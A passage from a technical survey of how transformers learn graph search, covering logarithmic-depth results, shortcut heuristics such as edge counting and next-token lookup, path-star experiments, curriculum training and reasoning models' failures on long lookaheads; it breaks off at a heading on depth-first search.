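If reach grows exponentially with depth, the depth a model needs grows only with the logarithm of the distance. If a model with L layers had a reach of 3ᴸ, 13 layers would be enough for a graph with a diameter of one million.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that, for less restricted transformers, a depth proportional to log D is enough to find the connected components of any undirected graph in which no component has a diameter above D. The model's width can grow much more slowly than the input. The proof compares a transformer with a network of computers that have limited memory and exchange messages in rounds. A transformer can imitate each round with about one layer, so known methods for such networks also work for transformers.

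They also show that narrow models probably cannot do better. This result depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which is about telling a single cycle of N nodes from two separate cycles of N/2 nodes. Every node has exactly two neighbours in both graphs, so looking at a small part of the graph is not enough to tell them apart. The conjecture is that computers that each have much less memory than the size of the input need a number of rounds of communication at least proportional to log N. If the conjecture is true, a transformer whose width grows more slowly than D needs a depth at least proportional to log D.

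Directed graphs seem harder. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* that logarithmic depth is also enough for directed reachability and shortest paths, but their proof needs a width slightly above the square root of the input length. They leave open whether extra blank tokens could replace the additional width.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer can use blank tokens to solve directed reachability, at least when the prompt gives the graph as an adjacency matrix. The model uses n³ blank tokens, one for every triple of nodes i, k and j. In each round, one layer checks at every triple whether i reaches k and k reaches j within the current distance. A second layer then checks, for each pair i and j, whether any k met both conditions, so the distance doubles every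 two layers. Another 17 layers at the start mostly identify which pair or triple each token stands for, and one layer at the end reads off the answer.

For the nine nodes of the running example, this model needs 26 layers and 729 blank tokens, while matrix powering solves the undirected version in two layers. But the model's weights work for graphs of every size, and only the number of repetitions changes. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 nodes and 80 layers for about 2.1 billion. However, 128 nodes require about two million blank tokens, and 2.1 billion nodes would require about 10²⁸.

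A fixed number of layers is probably not enough for graphs of every size. When the width grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length, fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates check whether enough of their inputs are on. Directed connectivity is among the hardest problems in NL, the class that a nondeterministic computer can solve with memory that grows only logarithmically with the input. Complexity theorists generally believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no such transformer can solve directed connectivity for all graphs. The same is true of undirected connectivity if L, the deterministic version of NL, contains problems outside TC⁰. Letting a fixed-depth model write out a logarithmic number of intermediate steps does not lift this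 limit.

Much wider models may need less depth if their feed-forward parts are powerful enough. Yehudai and colleagues show that two attention layers can distinguish one cycle from two if the width grows in proportion to n. The model collects all the edges at one position, where the feed-forward part solves the problem. For general undirected graphs, they sketch a similar method that randomly compresses each row of the adjacency matrix and works with high probability. This is consistent with the limit on fixed-depth models because their theory allows the feed-forward part to compute any function, so the search takes place there instead of across the attention layers.

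### What trained models reach

All these constructions use weights chosen by hand. To test their limit in practice, Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer Disentangled Transformer on random graphs of 24 nodes and a three-layer one on graphs of 64 nodes. On new graphs, the two-layer model was at least 99 per cent accurate for pairs up to 9 steps apart, and the three-layer model for pairs up to 27 steps apart. Both were unreliable beyond those distances. The drop came at the predicted distance in both experiments. Long distances are rare in random graphs, which could also reduce accuracy but would not alone explain this match.

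The theorem does not strictly cover these models, because training could make their weights negative. It also does not cover a two-layer transformer with layer normalisation and a feed-forward part, which nevertheless had the same limit of nine steps. That model was closer to a standard transformer, but its attention, like theirs, used ReLU instead of softmax.

Models can also learn doubling through training. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained models to find the last earlier occurrence of the current token, move to the token after it, and repeat this k times. Models with four, five and six layers did well for up to 4, 8 and 16 repetitions, respectively. Their attention patterns closely matched intermediate results in a hand-built solution, which is some evidence that they used the same mechanism. However, the task is simpler than graph search because each step has only one possible continuation.

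Other trained models use their depth less efficiently. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained models to track repeated rearrangements of five objects, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers. The six-layer model that Saparov and colleagues trained on lookaheads up to 12 also searched much less far than path merging allows at that depth. Ma and Sojoudi's training proof and experiments cover only the two-layer model, which does not look ahead, so they provide no evidence that training produces their look-ahead search.

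The weights of Disentangled Transformers show more directly what models learn. Ye and colleagues trained a one-layer model on eight-node graphs, and its W came close to a mixture of two patterns. One consists of multiples of the identity matrix, as in matrix powering. The other consists of blocks whose entries are all equal, which make the model respond to how many edges two nodes have, whether or not a path joins them. Deeper models converged to the same kind of mixture, with a balance that depends on the training data.

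## Which training data produce a search algorithm and which a shortcut

The choice of training examples matters as much as depth. A model with enough layers to search may still learn a simpler rule if that rule fits nearly all the examples, because learning to search would then lower the loss very little.

### Random, star and balanced graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* compares six-layer models trained on three kinds of graph. Each model trained on 883 million examples with up to 41 nodes.

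The first kind, which Saparov and colleagues call naïve, consists of the sparse random DAGs introduced earlier. The generator picks the start and the goal at random, and picks again if no path joins them. Paths in such graphs are short. If every node had exactly one parent, the last of 41 nodes would on average be only about 4.3 edges from the first, and two nodes picked at random are usually closer than that. A long lookahead requires both a long path and a wrong branch of about the same length from the same start, and the two rarely occur together.

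The second kind is the path-star graph, or star, with the start at its centre and the goal at the end of one arm. The number and length of the arms vary between examples.

The third kind, the balanced distribution, starts from a chosen lookahead L:

1. Make a chain of L edges from the start to the goal.
2. Add one or more wrong branches to the start, each with L or L + 1 edges.
3. Add a chain of random length that leads into the start.
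4. Add further nodes, each with up to three parents and three children, preferring to connect them to nodes that already have many edges.
5. Shuffle the node names.

With L = 4 and one wrong branch, the first two steps produce the running example. Both branches are equally long, so checking whether a branch ends soon does not help. The example still allows other shortcuts, because the start is the only node without an incoming edge and every other node has exactly one. A model can therefore trace E back to A without choosing between parents. Steps 3 and 4 remove these regularities but add at most about six nodes, so a balanced graph is still mostly a star.

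The model trained on naïve graphs did poorly on longer lookaheads, including some it had seen in training, such as a lookahead of 5. The star-trained model did reasonably well on balanced graphs but less well on naïve ones. One would expect this if it had learned to trace single parents backward, because nodes in naïve graphs can have up to four parents. The model trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three kinds of graph, although the version trained only on lookaheads up to 12 did not generalise to lookaheads beyond 14.

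These results show that random graphs can be a poor training set even when the generator can produce every kind of problem. The naïve generator can produce any DAG whose nodes have at most four parents, but it produces too few hard ones.

### Counting edges instead of searching

Ye and colleagues found a more specific shortcut in undirected graphs. They trained a standard two-layer transformer to predict which pairs of nodes are connected, using random graphs of 20 nodes. On new graphs of the same kind, it got every pair right almost every time. They then tested it on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, and on graphs made of two separate ten-node cliques, where each node has an edge to every other node in its clique. On both, it almost never got every pair right. Neither a broad search over training settings nor extra layers helped.

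Distance cannot explain these failures. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine steps apart, which two layers can span, and nodes in the same clique are one step apart.

To find the cause, Ye and colleagues turned to the Disentangled Transformer, the simplified model whose reach is 3ᴸ steps. Its attention scores depend on a learned matrix W, made up of n-by-n blocks. Since connectivity doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, W should not either. If every renumbering leaves a block unchanged, all its diagonal entries must be equal, and so must all its other entries. Each block then has the form

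aI + bJ,

where I is the identity matrix and J has a 1 in every entry. Ye and colleagues prove this for models with nonnegative weights that treat all nodes alike in every layer, and trained models come close to it.

The two terms do different things. As before, let *M* be the adjacency matrix with 1s on its diagonal, and let dᵢ be the number of 1s in row i, which is the number of neighbours of i plus one. The block that compares two rows of *M* contributes

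a(*M*²)(i,k) + b dᵢdₖ

to the attention score between nodes i and k. The first term counts the nodes that both rows have in common, so it is zero unless i and k are at most two steps apart. Over several layers, this term produces the powers of *M* that solve the problem, and Ye and colleagues call it the algorithmic channel. The second term is the heuristic channel. It depends only on how many neighbours the two nodes have.

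Suppose the undirected running example loses the edge between A and F, which leaves two chains, E–D–C–B–A and F–G–H–I. B and C are neighbours, while B and G are in different chains:

| Pair | Connected? | Nodes in common | Product of dᵢ and dₖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | Yes | 2 | 9 |
| B and G | No | 0 | 9 |

The heuristic channel gives the two pairs the same score. It is still useful in random graphs, because a node with many neighbours is probably in the largest component, and two such nodes are probably connected. It fails on two cliques, where every node has nine neighbours, because it gives high scores to pairs in different cliques even though no path connects them.

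### How the training graphs strengthen each channel

Which channel wins depends on the gradient. In the version of the loss that Ye and colleagues analyse, a total score of z for a pair means that the model considers it connected with probability 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to z is

α for a disconnected pair, and

−α/(e^(αz) − 1) for a connected pair.

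Gradient descent therefore lowers the score of every disconnected pair with the same force, however low that score already is. For a connected pair, the upward force shrinks as z grows. With α = 1, it is about 100 when z = 0.01 and the model is still missing the connection, and about 0.05 when z = 3 and the model has found it.

The algorithmic channel on its own raises z only for pairs that are connected and within reach. The heuristic channel raises z for all pairs. This gives three cases:

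- **Connected and within reach.** Both channels can raise the score at first. Once the algorithmic channel has made it large, the pair has almost no further effect on b.
- **Disconnected.** The algorithmic channel adds nothing to the score, so these pairs do not hold it back. The heuristic channel does add to the score, so they lower b at every update.
- **Connected but out of reach.** The algorithmic channel cannot raise the score at all. If b is small, z is close to zero and the force that raises b is very strong.

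If all connected pairs are within reach, only disconnected pairs still affect b late in training, and b falls towards zero. If many connected pairs are out of reach, b stays high, even though this makes the model wrong about disconnected pairs.

Suppose, for simplicity, that b affects all pairs equally, and consider only the pairs that the algorithmic channel cannot connect. The two forces balance when the model's probability for these pairs equals the share of them that are connected. If nine out of ten are connected, the heuristic channel settles at 90 per cent, but if only one in a hundred is, it settles at 1 per cent, which does little harm. In real graphs the degrees vary, so the channel can predict more accurately than a single average would.

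The undirected running example, with all its edges, is a chain of nine nodes and 36 pairs. A one-layer model can reach only three steps, so it misses 15 of the pairs, and training it on this graph favors counting edges. A two-layer model can reach all 36 pairs, so the graph does not favor counting edges in that model.

Ye and colleagues prove that b must end at zero if the downward force from disconnected graphs outweighs the upward force from connected ones. The proof assumes nonnegative weights of the form aI + bJ. Their experiment with one-layer models on eight-node graphs dropped these restrictions, and training still went as expected. Both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, while the model learned the easy pairs. The algorithmic channel then kept growing while the heuristic channel shrank. The heuristic channel did not disappear, because some of the training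 graphs had diameters above 3.

### Training only on graphs within reach

The remedy is therefore to train only on graphs whose diameter is within the model's reach. When Ye and colleagues did this for the one-layer model, the algorithmic channel came to account for nearly all of the sum of W's squared entries, and the heuristic channel never grew.

Making the graphs easier still was a mistake. Ye and colleagues varied the largest diameter allowed in training and tested the one-layer models on pairs of separate chains:

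| Largest training diameter | Result on chains of length 2 | Result on chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Learned | Failed |
| 3, the model's reach | Good | Good |
| 4 | Poor | Poor |

With a limit of 2, the model learned to search two steps but not three, although its single layer would have allowed three. To learn the three-step search, it needed training graphs that required three steps.

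The training data can include a few graphs beyond that limit without hurting accuracy. When Ye and colleagues mixed some back in, the model still got every pair right on separate chains as long as the algorithmic channel made up at least roughly 90 per cent of W. This is useful in practice because a model's exact reach may be uncertain.

The remedy also worked in a standard two-layer transformer, not just the simplified model. When trained only on 20-node graphs with a diameter of at most 9, the transformer generalised to two separate chains, whereas the same model trained on unrestricted graphs failed. It also did better on two cliques. The proofs do not cover this model, so the experiment is the main evidence that the explanation applies to it.

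### A shortcut through the correct answer

Shortcuts can come from the way models learn to write out paths, as well as from the graphs. In ordinary next-token training, the model predicts each node of a path given the correct nodes before it, a method called teacher forcing. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to plan.

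Their test is the path-star task. The prompt lists the edges of a star in random order, followed by the centre and the end of one arm, and the model has to write that arm from the centre outward. In the running example, with goal E, the model learns to write A B C D E. When it predicts C, B is already in its input, so it only has to find the edge that leaves B. It can predict D and E the same way, so only B requires a search.

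Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. They trained several models on 200,000 examples each, including a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and the non-transformer Mamba. All fit the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right arm about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five, roughly the same as guessing.

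To check that the models were using the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them a random first node and let them continue. In the running example, the path would start with A F even though the goal is E. The models nearly always followed that arm to its end, except on some stars with many arms, where training was difficult.

The lookup gives the right answer for every node after the first. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, once the lookup works, C, D and E no longer contribute to the loss, so the model has only B left to learn from. Finding B means going back from E several times, one edge at a time, and the loss gives little indication of which steps are already right, a difficulty Noroozizadeh and colleagues also describe for associative memory. With ten candidate operations for each of four steps, the model would have 10,000 sequences to try.

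Two changes to the training support this account. When the models had to write the path backward, as E D C B A, even those trained from scratch solved the task, because they could then find each node with a single lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct path in the model's input with meaningless tokens, which made lookup impossible. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned the task and generalised well. In the case examined in detail, the model learned the nodes nearest the goal first.

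### Is the shortcut to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) tested this explanation by training a model to output only the first node. With the rest of the path removed, the model had nothing to look up, but it still failed every time. The shortcut therefore does not block learning directly. The first node alone gives the model too little to learn from, which is consistent with the argument about lost supervision.

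The table shows the percentage of 11 training runs that succeeded for arms of four edges. A run succeeded if at least 95 per cent of the paths were right.

| Model and training | 2 arms | 3 arms | 4 arms | 5 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask, full path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal mask, first node only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal mask, path written backward | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Causal mask, question first, edges of each arm kept together | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
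| Causal mask, extra goal per graph | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Masked decoder with unmasked encoder, extra goal per graph | 9 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| No mask, extra goal per graph | 100 | 45 | 18 | 9 |
| No mask, more layers, extra goal per graph | 100 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

The fourth row shows that the order of the edges accounts for much of the difficulty. But listing each arm's edges together also makes the task trivial, because the arm's first node is always the same number of places before its last.

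The "extra goal" in the lower rows is meant to reduce overfitting. With two arms and 100 possible node names, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ combinations of graph and goal, of which the training set contains two million, so the model almost never sees the same graph with two different goals. It can therefore memorise accidental links between a graph's node names and the correct arm without learning that the answer depends on the goal. Frydenlund added a second copy of each graph with another goal. In the running example, the model would have to answer B when the goal is E and F when the goal is I, from the same list of edges.

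This helped the models that read the edge list without a causal mask. The models in the last two rows also learned to fill in randomly hidden parts of the path, and hiding those parts often makes the lookup impossible. A model with a causal mask still never succeeded, although Frydenlund proved that suitable weights exist.

### Adding shorter searches

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed a year later that causal models can learn the task. It attributes the earlier failures to path-star training data, which contain one-edge lookups and searches along a whole arm but no searches of intermediate length. A model trained on shorter searches could build up to the full one.

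The experiments used causal models with eight layers and a fresh set of examples throughout training, 100 million in all. With no other change to the training, the task remained unlearnable even on graphs of nine nodes. Each of the following changes made it learnable, at least on small graphs:

- **Hiding part of the path.** If the model cannot see B when it has to predict C, it must work back from E through D to C. These are the first steps of the search for B.
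- **Ranking all the nodes still to come.** At A, the model learns to score B above C, C above D, D above E, and all four above every other node. Finding D takes only one step back from the goal.
- **Choosing any node on the arm as the goal.** The model sometimes has to find the way to C or D instead of E.
- **Training on trees.** An arm may have side branches, which the model must write out before it continues towards the goal. This creates extra choices closer to the goal.
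- **Varying the length of the arms.** Short arms provide complete but easier versions of the same problem.

The third and fifth changes still allow the Clever Hans cheat. When the path is A B C, for instance, the model can still find C by looking up the edge from B. Training therefore doesn't have to prevent the cheat, provided that other examples teach the shorter searches. This also fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's counting argument. If a model can learn four operations one at a time, with ten candidates for each, it has about 40 possibilities to try instead of 10,000.

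As a remedy, Frydenlund had models first list the beginning and end of every arm in pairs, such as B with E and F with I. Training succeeded in only 4 of 80 runs. The models could usually name all the first nodes and all the last ones, but could not match them. Matching them doesn't require choosing an arm, so this failure also suggests that the hard part is following an arm through the shuffled edges rather than planning which one to take.

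Still, shorter searches don't always work. Letting any node be the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs when Frydenlund returned to a fixed training set, 100 possible names, and a question placed after the graph. The paper also does not explain why a model needs the intermediate steps. Its evidence that they are needed is that several quite different changes work, and all of them supply such steps.

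The explanation also accounts for why Saparov and colleagues' models learned to give only the next node, an output that Frydenlund found unlearnable. Their graphs covered every lookahead from the shortest to the longest, so a model that could choose between B and F when the goal was C needed only one more step to choose when the goal was D. Their models also had no causal mask and saw hundreds of millions of fresh examples, so the mixture of lengths may not be the only reason they succeeded.

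### Hard examples and the limits of depth

The advice from these studies seems to conflict. Saparov and colleagues add long searches that random graphs rarely contain, while Ye and colleagues remove graphs whose distances are too long.

The conflict disappears if the model has enough layers. Path merging can cover up to 32 steps in six layers, so all the hard examples in the balanced training data, where the longest lookahead is 20, are within reach. Ye and colleagues also found that graphs at the edge of a model's reach are essential, so they would keep such examples too. In a two-layer path-merging model, the sets cover two steps, so the running example, with a lookahead of 4, would already be too hard. More examples of this length could not teach that model to merge sets far enough.

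When an example requires a longer search than the model can perform, the effect on training depends on the shortcuts available. In random undirected graphs, counting edges gives a partly correct answer for distant pairs, so these examples strengthen the model's reliance on counting edges. The balanced generator removes most such cues. A model that cannot search far enough could then do little but guess, and would probably learn nothing useful from these examples rather than learning a misleading shortcut.

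This suggests another remedy for counting edges: keep the distant pairs but add disconnected graphs with many edges. A graph of two separate cliques would lower b sharply, because each pair of nodes from different cliques has a large product of degrees. By the gradient argument, enough such graphs should weaken the heuristic channel even in a model that cannot reach every connected pair. The model would then miss the distant pairs instead of predicting connections that don't exist.

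Keeping distances within the model's reach does not ensure success either. No two nodes in a 20-node graph can be more than 19 steps apart, and a three-layer model should be able to cover 27. By the gradient argument, a third layer should therefore fix the failure on separate chains, but Ye and colleagues found that adding layers to the standard transformer did not. One possible reason is that long distances are scarce, as in the naïve distribution. By a rough estimate, fewer than one in a hundred pairs in these random graphs are nine or more steps apart. However, the two-layer model that succeeded on restricted graphs was trained on just as few, so scarcity cannot be the whole explanation.

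Training on the path-star task fails for the opposite reason to training on the naïve distribution. Every path-star example requires a search of the same length, well within what an eight-layer model can represent, but there are no easier examples to learn from. Balanced data avoid both problems by including short and long lookaheads in equal numbers. A model trained only on the hardest problems it can represent could still end up guessing the first step, even though its training set follows the advice to add hard examples and keep them within the model's capacity.

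## Why larger graphs are harder to learn

Small transformers fail to learn search more often as their graphs grow, even with balanced training data and more than enough layers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports this failure and concludes that larger models will not overcome it. A larger graph has more nodes and edges to tell apart, longer paths and a longer prompt, and it may also make training less likely to succeed. A bigger model does help with some of these problems, but not with others.

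### Fewer successful runs

Saparov and colleagues kept the model at eight layers and a width of 16 and raised the maximum graph size. For each size, they trained 14 models with different random seeds on 236 million examples each. They counted a run as successful if its training accuracy reached 99.5 per cent. The share of successful runs fell towards zero as the graphs grew. The lowest loss among the successful models on ordinary random graphs also rose with graph size, at an increasing rate.

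A second experiment fixed the maximum graph size at 31 nodes and varied the model's width over a wide range, with four seeds per size. The models first reached a plateau at a loss of about 1, and some later learned the task. Larger models reached the plateau sooner, but model size had no visible relation to how much training they needed to learn the task.

A loss of 1 means the model gives the correct node a probability of about 37 per cent. A model that could find the start node's neighbours but couldn't tell which one leads to the goal would have roughly this loss. In the running example, it would choose between B and F at random, giving a loss of 0.69, and more branches would raise the loss. So models on the plateau can probably read edges but not yet search. If so, being larger helped them learn to read the graph but not to search it.

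The unusual design of these models does not explain the result. Saparov and colleagues found the same difficulties in models with a causal mask, learned embeddings and rotary position encoding, which are closer to current language models. They also tried writing each edge as a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". Larger graphs were again harder to learn, especially when difficulty was measured by computation. A longer edge list requires more computation per example, and each edge in this format takes 12 tokens instead of three.

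### Too many nodes or edges for the width

When a model stores the graph in its weights, a larger graph needs a larger table. Wang and colleagues trained models of width 120 on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes, with one to six layers and one to six heads. Accuracy tended to fall as the graphs grew. Extra heads made little difference, and extra layers helped slightly at best. They conclude that width matters most, which is consistent with a large table being hard to reproduce exactly with narrow matrices.

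However, the model only has to give the right nodes the highest scores, and two dimensions are enough for the edges of the running example. The nine nodes can be placed at equal distances around a circle, with B next to F. If the vector for each current node points towards the next node, and A's points midway between B and F, the correct next nodes always have the highest inner products.

Adding nodes to the circle shrinks the margin between the correct node's score and its neighbour's. With nine nodes, the neighbour's inner product is 23 per cent lower. With 500 nodes it is only 0.008 per cent lower, so the model would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 to produce the same gap. A narrow model should therefore lose accuracy gradually rather than fail as soon as the nodes outnumber its dimensions. It is also less surprising, then, that Khona and colleagues' model needed only about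 20 dimensions for 200 nodes.

Model width may not explain the whole drop in accuracy on larger graphs. The test set for Wang and colleagues' 100-node graph contained no pairs of degree 3 or more, which require joining the most training paths. The test sets for larger graphs did contain such pairs, which also made them harder. On Zhong and colleagues' 300-node graphs, wider models trained on next-token prediction did no better on pairs of degree 2.

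Cohen and colleagues found that when the graph is in the prompt, the width a model needs depends on the number of edges. They reasoned that a model needs more dimensions than the graph has edges in order to represent the line graph's Laplacian, which has one row per edge. A ten-node graph can have up to 45 edges, so a width of 32 should be too small and 64 should be enough. Their two-layer, four-head models behaved as predicted, and wider models reduced the loss faster. The model of width 32 learned when they capped the number of edges at 15 or 25, but failed when the cap was 35.

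The number of edges itself seems to contribute to these failures. Longer searches are an unlikely cause, because the longest shortest paths occur in sparse graphs, which remain in the training data under every cap. The graphs that a higher cap adds are dense and mostly have short distances.

The Laplacian explanation is less certain, because Spectral Line Navigation needs only one eigenvector for about 80 per cent of graphs, not the whole matrix. The model may instead have trouble keeping so many edge vectors distinct in 32 dimensions. Training models with widths just below and just above 45 would show whether the threshold lies at the number of edges.

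### When training does not find a solution

Too little width does not seem to explain the failures in Saparov and colleagues' experiments, since wider models did not leave the plateau any sooner. Depth is not the obstacle either. A problem with lookahead L needs two branches of at least L edges each, and so at least 2L + 1 nodes, which limits a 31-node graph to a lookahead of 15. With maximal merges, path merging needs five layers to cover 15 steps, and eight layers could cover 128. Longer distances can exceed a model's reach, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but path merging needs only one more layer each time the distance doubles.

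The strongest evidence that training is the problem is that results differ between seeds. If some runs succeed at a given graph size, the architecture can represent a solution and gradient descent can find it. The other runs use the same architecture and data distribution, so they must fail because of their initial weights or the particular examples they see.

At sizes where no run succeeds, this argument no longer applies, but the result still depends on the training budget. Saparov and colleagues' nearly perfect six-layer model for 41-node graphs trained on 883 million examples in batches of 1,024. The scaling experiments used 236 million examples in batches of 256, because of limited GPU memory. Both come to roughly 900,000 weight updates, but each update in the successful run was less noisy because it used four times as many examples. A model that failed within the smaller budget might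 have succeeded with more data or larger batches.

The balanced distribution may also lengthen the plateau as graphs grow. It uses every lookahead equally often, so about 13 per cent of problems have a lookahead of 1 or 2 when the maximum is 15, but only 4 per cent do when the maximum is 50. If models learn long searches by building on short ones, as Frydenlund's experiments suggest, they have fewer short searches to start from when graphs are larger.

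### Lengthening the search in stages

One remedy is curriculum learning, which starts with easy problems and makes them harder as the model improves. Saparov and colleagues suggested it in 2024 but did not test it. Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, did so with pretrained language models:

1. Train on problems whose lookahead is equally likely to be any number from 1 to L. At first, L equals a chosen step size.
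2. When accuracy over recent training examples reaches 98 per cent, raise L by the step size.
3. At the same time, enlarge the pool of node names to 2(L + 1), just enough to give every node in a problem its own name.

The problems are proofs in English with made-up words as node names, and the model has to give the next step without writing out any reasoning. At L = 4, the hardest problems have nine nodes in two chains with a shared start, as in the running example.

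Trained in stages with a step size of 8, Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, reached 98 per cent accuracy on lookaheads up to 256. The hardest of these problems have 513 nodes. A copy trained on the full range from the start levelled off at about 45 per cent, which may be little better than guessing, since even the hardest problems offer only two branches. For maximum lookaheads between 96 and 128, training on the full range from the start also succeeded but needed 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation.

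Training also stalls if the steps between stages are too large. It stalled at a lookahead of 128 with steps of 64, and at 192 with steps of 32. With steps of 1 it did not stall, but it reached a lookahead of only 145 on a budget that was enough to reach 256 with steps of 8 or 16.

The number of names also affected learning. When Huang and colleagues used the full pool of names from the start, the model had completed a lookahead of only 96 by the time a model trained with a growing pool completed 128. They suggest that with a large pool, the model sees each name in fewer contexts and is more likely to memorise. Part of the difficulty of large graphs may therefore come from the number of names rather than the length of the search.

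However, these graphs are simpler than the balanced ones because a model can trace the goal back to the start without choosing between incoming edges. When the hardest problems allowed up to three or four branches, with a correspondingly larger pool of names, the lookahead completed within the same budget fell from 128 to 72 and 64 respectively. A model could average 98 per cent while guessing on roughly the ten longest of the 256 lookaheads. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can learn very long searches in a single pass through its layers, but weaker evidence that it can search any graph of 500 nodes.

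Some evidence suggests that the training teaches more than a trick for two chains. Qwen3-1.7B, trained in stages up to a lookahead of 48, did better on 11 of 14 other reasoning benchmarks than a copy trained directly with the same amount of computation. But these results come from a single training seed, and accuracy on several benchmarks rose and fell between stages.

### What a larger model adds

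Using steps of 1, Huang and colleagues also compared four sizes of Pythia, a family of models pretrained on the same data. The table shows the lookahead each size reached after a million PFLOPs (one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations) and the estimated limit of its progress.

| Parameters | Lookahead reached | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 9 | – |
| 410 million | 44 | 51 |
| 1.4 billion | 58 | 82 |
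| 2.8 billion | 94 | 235 |

Here the larger models searched farther with the same amount of computation. The smallest never got past a lookahead of 9.

The estimated limits come from fitting a curve to the lookahead L reached after an amount of computation C:

L = Lₘₐₓ(1 − exp(−(C/C₀)ᵏ)).

The evidence for a limit is fairly convincing for the model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model reached a lookahead of 75, and the last five stages used about 42 per cent of its computation. A curve with a limit, fitted to the first 70 per cent of the stages, predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.7 steps, compared with 16 for a curve without one. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 17 steps with a limit and 24 without, so its estimated limit of 324 is much less certain. Even a reliable limit would apply only to this training procedure, and the network might still be capable of longer searches with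 other weights.

These experiments do not directly refute Saparov and colleagues' scaling result, because several conditions changed at once. Huang and colleagues used pretrained models, a curriculum and simpler graphs, and they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each size of Pythia. Saparov and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, which may have suited some sizes better than others. They also ran only four seeds per size, and results differed greatly between seeds, so they could have missed a moderate benefit from larger models.

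Pretraining had a particularly large effect. With 1.5 million PFLOPs, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 23 from random weights and 63 from pretrained weights. Qwen3-0.6B reached 35 from random weights, and its pretrained version reached the same lookahead with about 117 times less computation. The comparison of sizes covers only pretrained models, so it is still unclear whether size alone helps a model that learns search from scratch. But the broader prediction that scale will not help now looks too pessimistic.

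Saparov and colleagues also mention looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* tests such a model, but only on paths of up to 12 edges. Its results support looping as a way to add depth, but they do not show that looping helps training succeed on large graphs.

### Reasoning models on long searches

Large language models usually have no special training on graph problems, but they can write out their search before answering. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested three models trained to reason at length (DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o3) and two without such training (DeepSeek's V3 and GPT-4o). On the hard problems in an existing benchmark, o3-mini was right 99 per cent of the time and R1 96 per cent, but those problems had an average lookahead below 2.

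Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore generated new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start, and asked the models for a complete path. The accuracy of R1 and o3-mini dropped abruptly, mostly at lookaheads between 100 and 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. Because o3 was expensive to run, they tested it only on small subsets of the problems. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it solved 10 per cent of the problems with two branches and none of those with more.

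When the same graphs appeared as English sentences and the models only had to name the next step, the reasoning models failed at much smaller lookaheads, about 16 to 32. Their accuracy was then about 50% with two branches and 25% with four, the same as guessing.

This resembles the plateau in small models, but R1's written reasoning suggests a different cause. Rameshkumar and colleagues read 20 of R1's attempts on graphs with lookaheads of at least 300 in which it wrongly answered that no path existed. In 15, R1 missed a necessary edge partway along a path, and in the other 5 it missed one of the edges at the start. In the running example, a model with a sound search procedure that failed to find C→D in the edge list would abandon the upper branch, follow the lower one correctly to I, and answer that E was unreachable.

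Tests on single chains support this explanation. A chain has no branches to choose between, yet accuracy still fell on long chains. When the prompt listed the edges in path order, all the models were nearly perfect. The reasoning models rarely reached the output length limits and tended to write less as the lookahead increased, so those limits did not cause the drop in accuracy.

Failure by both the small and the large models doesn't imply a shared limit of the transformer architecture, because the experiments tested different things. The small-model experiments tested whether training on a task succeeds, while these tests measure how well large models handle a task they were not specifically trained on. The large models could also write out intermediate steps, which Saparov and colleagues' models could not do in the scaling experiments. The five large models date from 2024 and the first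 half of 2025, so the lookaheads at which they failed are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

Targeted training can also matter more than size. On a simpler version of the same English problems, Huang and colleagues' 0.6-billion-parameter model handled lookaheads at least eight times as long as those at which the reasoning models had begun to guess, and it wrote out no steps.

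## Training models to write out the search

A model that writes only the correct path must identify the branch that leads to the goal before taking it. If the model can also write down wrong turns, it only has to find an unvisited neighbour at each step, or go back if there is none.

In the running example, with start A and goal E, a depth-first search that enters the F branch first goes as follows:

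1. At A, neither B nor F has been visited. The search moves to F.
2. It continues through G and H to I, which has no outgoing edges.
3. It backs up through H, G and F, none of which has another neighbour to try, and returns to A.
4. B is now the only unvisited neighbour of A, so the search moves to B and continues through C and D to E.

The full trace is A F G H I H G F A B C D E, with eight moves forward and four back. On a graph of n nodes, a search takes at most 2n − 2 moves, because it enters and backs out of each node other than the start at most once.

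### Predicting the next step of a depth-first search

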